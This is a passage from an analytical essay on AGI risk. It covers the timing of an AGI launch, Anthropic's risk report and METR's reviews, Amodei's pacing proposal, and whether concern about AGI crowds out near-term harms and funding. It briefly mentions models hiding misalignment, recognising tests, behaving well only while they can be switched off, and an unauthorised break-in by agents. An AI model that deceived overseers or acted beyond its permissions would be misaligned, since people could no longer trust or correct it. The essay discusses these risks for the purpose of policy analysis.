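Even a modest concern for later generations would justify a much longer wait. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 10% a year, the best launch date for existing people comes after 9.4 years, when the risk is still 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for later generations, they could wait until year 20, when the risk would be about 6%.

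Bostrom himself made the best-known case for giving future people full weight. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he pointed out that a civilisation spread across the galaxies could support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay wastes a vast amount of potential value. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years.

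Häggström also quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom estimates that lowering existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström warned politicians long ago against taking this claim literally as a guide to policy. He thinks the warning applies even more strongly to the new paper, which could lead them to accept much larger risks. Both conclusions depend on multiplying a probability that nobody can measure by an enormous benefit.

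The impersonal view still limits how long we should wait, because other disasters could end humanity before it launches AGI. We can adapt Bostrom's timing formula by replacing the 2.5% yearly chance that a person dies with the much smaller chance that humanity dies out. If that chance were 0.1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the best delay in our example would be about 38 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be under 1%.

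Jones gets a different result when he gives the future more weight. If the AI leaves lifespans unchanged, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, as in "Astronomical Waste". But if it halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. The figure is this high partly because he holds the birth rate fixed, so the lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example without that growth, he still finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

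His result depends on the assumption that society must launch the AI now or never. If society refuses the AI in his model, no later generation gets the longer lives. If it could instead launch a safer version fifty years from now, only the people who died in the meantime would miss out, and everyone after them would benefit. A person who cares about the distant future and believes that AGI can be made safer should therefore be willing to wait, however much longer AGI would let people live.

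### Adopting a dangerous technology gradually

Society may also learn how dangerous a technology is by using a little of it. Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled this in "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2023). Their main point, as Jones summarises it, is that delaying adoption can be best if the harm the technology might do is partly irreversible.

Suppose a technology will bring 200 units of benefit, spread evenly over twenty years, and has a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of irreversible harm. Adopting it everywhere today has an expected value of 200 − 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 units. If society instead waits a year, finds out whether the technology is harmful and adopts it only if it is safe, the expected value is 0.90 × 190 = 171 units. Waiting gives up 10 units of benefit but avoids an expected loss of 100. Society would have much less reason to wait if it could undo the harm by switching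 the technology off.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual, speeding up as people become more confident that the technology is safe. It should begin in sectors where misuse would do little damage, so scheduling software should come before power grids or weapons. A more productive technology can call for slower adoption, because if its potential harm grows with its abilities, faster improvement puts more at stake before anyone knows whether it is safe. Companies left to themselves will adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the harm.

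This is a better reason to separate near-term automation from AGI than the claim that everyday tasks are worthless. A firm that gives an AI agent its invoices benefits now, and the agent's mistakes are usually easy to correct. Other firms can also learn from those mistakes. The lessons will be less useful, though, if the worst dangers appear only in more capable systems. An AI that behaves well while people can switch it off may not do so once they can't, and even a long record of correctly processed invoices would not show whether it will.

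### What is known about the actual risk?

Bostrom's tables cover risks from 1% to 99% because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the danger of AGI. Researchers can study only existing models, and the best public evidence about those models comes from the companies that make them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers three kinds of catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists them as models acting against people's intentions in high-stakes settings, AI speeding up AI research, and chemical or biological weapons. On the first, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", but thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. The conclusion that the overall risk is low therefore depends heavily on the models not being secretly hostile. Anthropic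 also lists reasons it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In October, METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk from the models of July 2026 was probably low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

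If today's models are safe because they are weak, the risk will rise as they improve unless other protections improve too. A year without a catastrophe is good evidence about the safety of the models people used that year, but AGI would have abilities that none of them had, so the same record is only weak evidence that it would be safe.

METR looked at the second danger in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. For this work METR saw much more of the company's private data, most of which the public can't check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most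 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

So independent reviews support the view that current models pose a low risk of catastrophe, but there is hardly any evidence for estimating the risk from AGI. Someone who puts that risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% can both accept these reviews.

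### Amodei's proposal for short waits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to build AGI more slowly without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but that its abilities are now improving too fast for safety work to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully companies build AI, so he rejects comparisons to rolling dice with fixed odds. He opposes a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first.

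The essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to wait 14 days. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

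Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods after each new AI model using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how fast AI might advance. In its forecasts, 60-day waits delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, and 14-day waits delayed it by 37 days. The delays are shorter than one might expect because companies can continue their research during each wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

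Even on Bostrom's person-affecting view, a small reduction in risk would justify delays this short. The average person has about a 0.9% chance of dying in 126 days, so the 60-day rule would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by just under one percentage point. For the 14-day version, a quarter of a point would be enough. The true loss from waiting is smaller still, because superintelligence would not immediately stop people from dying. The waits are also well timed, because researchers would already have the new model and could test it before it helps to build the next one.

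Critics accept that the waits would do some good but think they are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes that superintelligence is six generations of models away, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while their government seeks an international agreement.

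Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so he and Lifland mainly disagree about how quickly safety research can progress. In Bostrom's model, how long existing people should wait depends heavily on that speed. With a starting risk of 50%, they should wait about four years if the risk halves every year, and more than nine if it falls by a tenth each year. A 60-day rule that delays superintelligence by four months provides much less time than either.

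## Does attention to AGI crowd out nearer problems?

Guarding against AGI takes researchers, money and legislators' time. So does dealing with harm AI already causes, such as biased hiring decisions or chatbots that encourage self-harm. Many critics think AGI takes more than its share. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought people worried about an AI apocalypse were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial.

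Some of these critics object to building AGI, some to guarding against it, and some to discussing it at all. Whether they are right may also depend on what they think AGI takes from nearer problems: public concern, money, skilled people or space in legislation.

### Three versions of the complaint

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Anyone who expects AGI to solve major problems can use that expectation to excuse almost any present harm. One of the institute's examples is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change.

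The institute thinks talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about existing AI and keeps investors paying for ever larger models. It also thinks such talk devalues practical knowledge. Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have had to do the same over facial recognition in classrooms. They find it harder to be heard if everyone expects a machine to be expert in everything soon. The institute also blames people who warn about extinction, because describing AI as all-powerful makes it more attractive to investors and reduces the policy debate to whether to speed up or slow down.

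Hanna and Bender are more concerned about public services. They call claims of AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract", and cite California governor Gavin Newsom's suggestion that AI can help solve traffic problems and homelessness. They also cite "universal basic compute", an idea from OpenAI's Sam Altman that would give everyone a share of access to AGI, much as a basic income would give everyone money. Promises that AI will solve such problems later could well weaken the pressure to address them now. But neither Hanna and Bender nor the institute traces a particular cut in public services to a belief in AGI.

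In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues argue that talk of AGI worsens six traps that harm research itself.

| Trap | Alleged harm to research |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | Researchers use one word for different goals, so they never argue about which goal is worth pursuing |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague goals make claims hard to refute, and researchers pass off exploratory results as tests of a hypothesis |
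| Presuming value-neutrality | Political choices about which abilities matter look like technical ones |
| Goal lottery | Luck and incentives decide the goals, as when researchers chase benchmark scores that reveal little about real use |
| Generality debt | Developers put off deciding what a system is for, which makes it hard to test |
| Normalised exclusion | Affected communities, other disciplines and laboratories without huge computers have little influence |

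In an earlier case of the goal lottery, researchers neglected neural networks for decades while the industry put its money into expert systems, which followed hand-written rules. To avoid repeating the mistake, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals and share computing power more evenly among those goals.

The paper dates from early 2025, and concentrating on general systems has since produced good results, at least in mathematics. The paper acknowledges that most of the six problems also exist in AI research unrelated to AGI, and it doesn't measure how much worse AGI talk makes them.

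It also considers the reply that researchers could keep AGI as the goal and define it better, for instance with levels like those for automated driving. It answers that people value AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, and having many goals conflicts with that. This is a good argument against making AGI the main goal of all AI research, but it doesn't show that nobody should pursue AGI.

### Do warnings about extinction distract the public?

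The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024, recruiting 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about AI's present harms, a third about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

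The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the ratings given by people who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and some of so many tests will look significant by chance, so the last column uses p-values they adjusted for the number of tests.

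| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short (p = 0.051) |
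| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They thought both kinds of harm would matter about equally.

The experiments don't test everything critics mean by distraction. Participants read five headlines once, while the public has been reading such stories for years. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas editors have limited front-page space. If a story about extinction replaces one about biased software, readers miss the information in the second, and a comparison with people who read nothing can't detect that loss. The participants also weren't legislators or foundation directors, who have to choose between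 problems.

The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far in citing the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes made the narrower claim that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

Warning about extinction may not be a very effective way to get public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. Concern about AI rises more reliably when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, people who want the public to worry about AGI have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

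### Where the money goes

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Most of the growth comes from AI infrastructure, and the total is nearly three times what they spent two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

No comparable total exists for work on AI's dangers, but the commitments of large funders give an idea of the scale.

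| Spending | Amount | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | $720–740 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety, 2024 | $168 million | $168 million |
| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | $500 million over five years | $100 million |

The second row, from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, covers technical safety research, security and training new people for the field. The foundation says it now gives substantially more. The third row comes from the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, which describes a programme on AI's effects on work, education, democracy, security and the arts. Neither row includes spending by companies, governments or other donors.

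Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, about 1,500 times the $168 million that Coefficient Giving granted for safety work that year. The difference in funding between the two kinds of protective work is tiny by comparison. If Coefficient Giving had given all of that money to work on present harms, the companies would still have outspent that work by several hundred to one.

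We can't count the companies' spending as money for AGI, though, because the same data centres also run everyday products, and some of Amazon's spending goes on warehouses. If the companies hadn't spent the money, shareholders would probably have kept it or invested it elsewhere rather than funding studies of biased software. The infrastructure is more likely to crowd out other users of chips, electricity and construction workers. University researchers already feel this. Even the top universities have only a fraction of the computing power that many companies use, according to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, so companies largely decide what AI research is for.

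Governments do little to correct the imbalance. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investors put in $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Crowding out is more plausible within a single foundation, because money it grants to AGI safety can't go to anything else. But Coefficient Giving, which funds AGI safety, has also promised $1 billion to GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives. GiveWell expects its total grants to approach or exceed $1 billion this year, up from $418 million in 2025 (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). So funding AGI safety has not stopped the foundation from supporting people who need help now, though it might have given them more otherwise.

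AI may also increase the total available for giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That would pay for much work on both kinds of danger. But funding for the people who check AI companies would then depend on the value of those companies' shares. Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, already runs on a $36 million grant from Berger's foundation.

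### Where the people go

In March 2026 a columnist estimated that the people who work on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight (Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). This rough guess suggests that the field is too small to have taken many people away from other work, and that moving all of them to the study of present harms would have little effect on the AI companies.

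Small numbers matter more in research, where a few hundred people can make up a whole field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines coauthorship among 4,564 researchers who had each contributed to at least two papers on AI safety or AI ethics. Safety researchers mostly study the dangers of more capable systems, and ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as bias. The two groups rarely work together. They may therefore duplicate work or miss each other's ideas, but this doesn't show that one has grown at the other's expense. To find out, we would need to know what safety researchers would have done otherwise, and many might have worked on making AI more capable.

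### Did frontier AI laws displace other rules?

In the last two years, several governments have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. If these laws crowded out rules on present harms, governments should have had trouble passing both.

| Place | Rules for the most capable models | Rules on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, which requires published safety plans and incident reports (signed September 2025) | SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to respond safely to talk of suicide (signed October 2025) |
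| New York | The RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53 (signed December 2025) | A law on companion chatbots (in force since November 2025) |
| European Union | Duties for developers of the most capable general models (since August 2025) | Bans on social scoring and some other uses (since February 2025) |
| US Congress | None | The Take It Down Act, against sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes (May 2025) |

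California passed a law on present harms and a law on frontier AI within a few weeks of each other, and the European Union covered both in a single law, the AI Act. Congress has passed only a law on a present harm. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the frontier AI law the state later passed. That month he also signed more than a dozen other AI bills, several of them about deepfakes.

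Some rules on present harms have been blocked or delayed. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required human review when employers rely on software to discipline or fire people. He said it was too broad. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring by up to 16 months, while the duties for general-purpose models were already in force. These cases are consistent with the claim that AGI distracts from nearer problems, but they have other explanations. Businesses complained about the cost of complying, and the technical standards for the European rules weren't ready. Colorado also postponed its law against algorithmic discrimination, though it had passed no frontier law that could have displaced it.

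Regulators can also work on both problems at once because different regulators have different powers. In October 2026, a federal body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. That week's news also included a lawsuit that didn't depend on the report, in which eight state attorneys general use consumer-protection law to accuse OpenAI of harming minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

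Promises about AGI have been a bigger threat to these rules than warnings about it. The proposed ten-year ban on state regulation, which Hanna and Bender link to such promises, would have blocked many state laws on both frontier AI and present harms. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. Opponents of regulation have also spent heavily on elections. Hashim and Irwin describe how the political fund Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and aimed to discourage AI regulation in general. By October 2026 it had reported a quarter with no new donations, while *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) described a surge of spending by supporters of regulation. Supporters of frontier laws and supporters of rules on present harms therefore often face the same opponents.

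The AI Now Institute has a stronger case about who gets heard. According to Stanford HAI, the number of witnesses at hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Industry's share rose from 13% to 37%, while academics' share fell to 15%. Seats at a hearing are limited, so an executive may well have taken one that could have gone to a nurse or a teacher. But companies would want those seats even if nobody had heard of AGI, because ordinary regulation affects their profits too.

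### Can the two sides help each other?

People who study AI's social effects often describe themselves as working on near-term or long-term problems. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that this division mixes up four separate choices: whether to study present or more advanced AI, immediate or distant effects, well-understood or speculative problems, and harms of every size or only the largest. Each choice is a matter of degree, and people can combine them in different ways, for example by studying the distant effects of present AI.

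Present AI can have effects that last for generations, for example by changing how much privacy people expect or by making an existing inequality permanent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected these effects because they emerge too slowly to interest those who study near-term problems and involve AI too ordinary to interest those who study AGI.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the two camps misunderstand each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts expected superintelligence to be far off. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the real disagreement was about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Better communication would help in such cases but wouldn't remove real conflicts.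 Someone who thinks we owe most to the worst-off people alive today will still want to spend money differently from someone who gives future generations equal weight.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that people can cooperate despite such conflicts through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They are useful when a problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement won't end soon.

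Surveillance is one of their examples. Suppose a law required police to get a judge's permission before using AI to transcribe and search people's phone calls. A civil liberties group might support it because such software already harms prisoners and dissidents. Someone worried about advanced AI might support it because a future government could use much better tools to stay in power and impose its values indefinitely. Both could draft and lobby for the same bill without discussing superintelligence.

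Stix and Maas think experts also have more influence when they act together. In the 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on specific policy goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. By contrast, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s and missed a chance to get politicians interested in developing the technology responsibly. Two cases can't prove the rule, especially since both governments came to want what the opponents of missile defences were arguing for.

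The agreements have weaknesses too. If they are vague, everyone can sign up to "responsible AI" and nothing will change, so Stix and Maas want them tied to specific measures. The agreements can also break down when the next issue comes up. The allies in the phone-call example might disagree about Aguirre's plan for chips that reveal their location and stop working without a regulator's permission. One ally would see the plan as a way to prevent AGI, while the other might see it as another tool for surveillance. But if their first bill had already passed, the police would still need a judge's permission.

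## How should effort be divided when the larger stakes are uncertain?

People who disagree about AGI can back the same law on police use of AI, but a foundation with $10 million left to give has to choose between funding research on controlling AGI and protecting children from malaria. To compare the two, it has to allow for the chance that AGI never arrives, that AGI turns out to be safe, or that the research achieves nothing.

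### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Foundations and career advisers often compare problems by three measures. Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort the problem already gets, since an extra dollar is a bigger percentage increase in a small field than in a large one. Multiplying the three gives the good that one more dollar would do:

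value of solving it all × share solved by 1% more effort × percentage increase per dollar.

Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 5% chance of killing everyone. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.05 × 8 billion = 40 million lives, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive. Suppose also that the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing this, and that 1% more effort would remove 0.01% of the danger. A $10 million grant is 1% more effort, so it would save 40 million × 0.0001 = 4,000 lives in expectation. If the world already spent $10 billion, the same grant would add only 0.1% and save 400 lives, even though the danger would be just as large.

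The $1 billion figure is an informed guess. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important dangers of advanced AI. At $250,000 each, 4,000 people would cost $1 billion. Qureshi, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks these dangers as the world's most pressing problems because they are large, urgent and neglected.

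The same measures count against spending more on building AGI, even for someone who expects enormous benefits from it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest about $730 billion this year. If that brings AGI a year closer, another $10 million brings it about seven minutes closer. Roughly 850 people die in that time, so the money would save at most that many lives even if AGI immediately ended all deaths.

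### What would AGI safety work have to achieve?

Suppose the foundation could spend its $10 million on a near-term project that saves lives for $5,000 each. That price is an assumption, but estimates for the best malaria charities are of the same order. The project would save 2,000 lives. To save as many in expectation, AGI safety work would have to lower the chance of everybody's death by

2,000 ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 4 million.

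If AGI has only a 10% chance of arriving and the work is useless without it, the work has to achieve ten times as much in the cases where AGI does arrive. It would have to lower the danger by 1 in 400,000, for example from 5% to 4.99975%, which is a reduction of one part in 20,000. The table changes one input at a time.

| Assumptions | Expected deaths | Share of the danger that $10 million must remove |
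|---|---|---|
| AGI 10% likely, 5% danger if it arrives | 40 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| AGI 80% likely | 320 million | 1 in 160,000 |
| Danger of 25% | 200 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Danger of 0.1% | 800,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Near-term project costs $50,000 a life | 40 million | 1 in 200,000 |

Raising the chance of AGI from 10% to 80% changes the requirement by a factor of 8, while raising the danger from 0.1% to 25% changes it by a factor of 250. We know even less about what the grant would achieve. A good one might remove a thousandth of the danger, a typical one a ten-millionth, and a bad one might add to it. The usual complaint that AGI is speculative therefore concerns the input that matters least, unless the critic puts the chance of AGI far below 10%. Doubt that anybody knows how to make AGI safer is a much better argument.

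The cost of the near-term project matters too. American regulators will spend about $13 million to prevent a death, and a driverless-car project that barely met that standard would save less than one life with the foundation's money. AGI safety work could match that for the same money by lowering the chance that everyone dies by about 1 in 10 billion. Cheap healthcare in poor countries is therefore the serious competitor for AGI safety money, and is much harder to beat than most everyday automation.

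The calculation so far counts all lives equally, which favours AGI safety work. A child saved from malaria this year may live another sixty years. If a catastrophe came in 2050, perhaps 6.5 billion of today's people would still be alive, with about 25 years left on average. Counting years of life instead of lives makes the requirement about three times as demanding, or roughly 1 in 1.4 million.

People who run near-term projects can also learn faster whether their work is succeeding. Waymo counts its crashes, and a malaria charity can check whether fewer children are dying. An AGI safety researcher can't observe whether their work prevented a catastrophe, so bad work can go on for years without anyone noticing.

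### When do forecasters expect AGI?

The 10% chance in the example is lower than most forecasters would give for this century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that set a demanding standard for AGI. A system on sale to the public would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

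Other forecasters expect AGI sooner, partly because they define it differently. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, was once fifty years away but had moved to 2033 by February 2026. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 when machines would outperform people at every task. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for a milestone short of AGI from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is AI so good at programming that an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

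| Forecast | Milestone | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, late 2023 | Machines beat people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | One AI system meets four conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in all desk work | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 |
| AI Futures Project, mid-2026 (one forecaster) | AI does all of a company's programming | 60% by January 2030, 80% by 2035 |

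The third row multiplies the panel's conditional dates by its 80%. The result is rough because the two medians may come from different people. The last row assumes that only technical difficulty slows companies down.

Kokotajlo's simplest calculation shows how much such dates depend on a few guesses. He estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 100%. He thinks the gain doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to programmers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Getting from 100% to 1,900% takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in spring 2028. The date would move to about early 2030 if the gain doubled every ten months instead, or if today's gain were only 4%, which he regards as a rough lower bound. His estimate of today's gain relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, and METR's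 trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed.

Forecasters often change their minds. According to FutureSearch (2026), most of the forecasters it tracks moved their dates closer between 2023 and 2025. Several then moved them further away, and everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it closer again.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem around 2054. OpenAI published its computer-checked solution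 to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Their record is therefore a reason to expect new abilities earlier than the panel's median, but not a reason to expect the economy to change earlier. The record also covers only 18 months, and people who underestimated progress on mathematics problems may still be right about the last few occupations on the panel's list.

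80,000 Hours argues that we should act on the risks of AGI even though experts disagree about them. If 30% of experts said your plane would explode, you would act on the warning even though 70% disagreed. That is a good reason to take AGI seriously, but a foundation can't use it to decide how much to spend. A passenger can easily avoid the danger by staying on the ground, but nobody knows what it would cost to avoid the dangers of AGI.

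### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

A chance of 1 in 4 million is so small that multiplying it by eight billion lives can look like a trick. "Pascal's Mugging", a 2009 dialogue by Bostrom, is the best-known version of this worry. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

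Philosophers use the word fanaticism for the view that even a tiny chance of a great enough good is better than any certain good. Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to avoid. Suppose you start with a certain prize and would always give up 1% of your chance of winning for a prize ten times as good. After 2,000 such trades, your chance would be about 1 in 540 million (0.99^2,000). To avoid preferring that chance to the certain prize, you have to refuse one of the trades even though it looks just as good as the trade before, or deny that a long series of improvements leaves you better off.

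AGI safety work is less like Pascal's mugging than it first seems, because the probability of catastrophe isn't tiny. The median researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave about a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. One grant has only a tiny effect on that risk, but one vote also has only a tiny chance of changing a national election, and most people don't consider voting fanatical. If 10,000 grants each lowered the risk by 1 in 4 million, together they would lower it by 1 in 400, which is large enough for governments to take seriously.

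However, we can estimate from election results roughly how likely one vote is to be decisive, and we have no comparable data for safety grants. Somebody who puts a grant's chance of being decisive at 1 in 4 million could as easily have written 1 in 400 million. Funders who compare many such guesses and choose the highest will tend to choose overestimates. A sensible funder would therefore discount the highest estimates and ask for other evidence, such as whether a research group's earlier methods worked on existing models.

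### What if the work backfires?

Weizenbaum thought that the side effects of a technology matter more than its direct effects, and attempts to make technology safer have side effects too. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million, partly hoping to influence its approach to safety. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, which intensified the race to build AGI. Nobody can say with confidence whether the grant made the world safer.

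Suppose a grant has a 60% chance of lowering the danger and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times that of a grant that was sure to help, so to match the near-term project, it has to achieve five times as much when it succeeds as one that was sure to help. If the chance of raising the danger were 50%, the expected benefit would be zero, and no amount of money would make the grant worthwhile.

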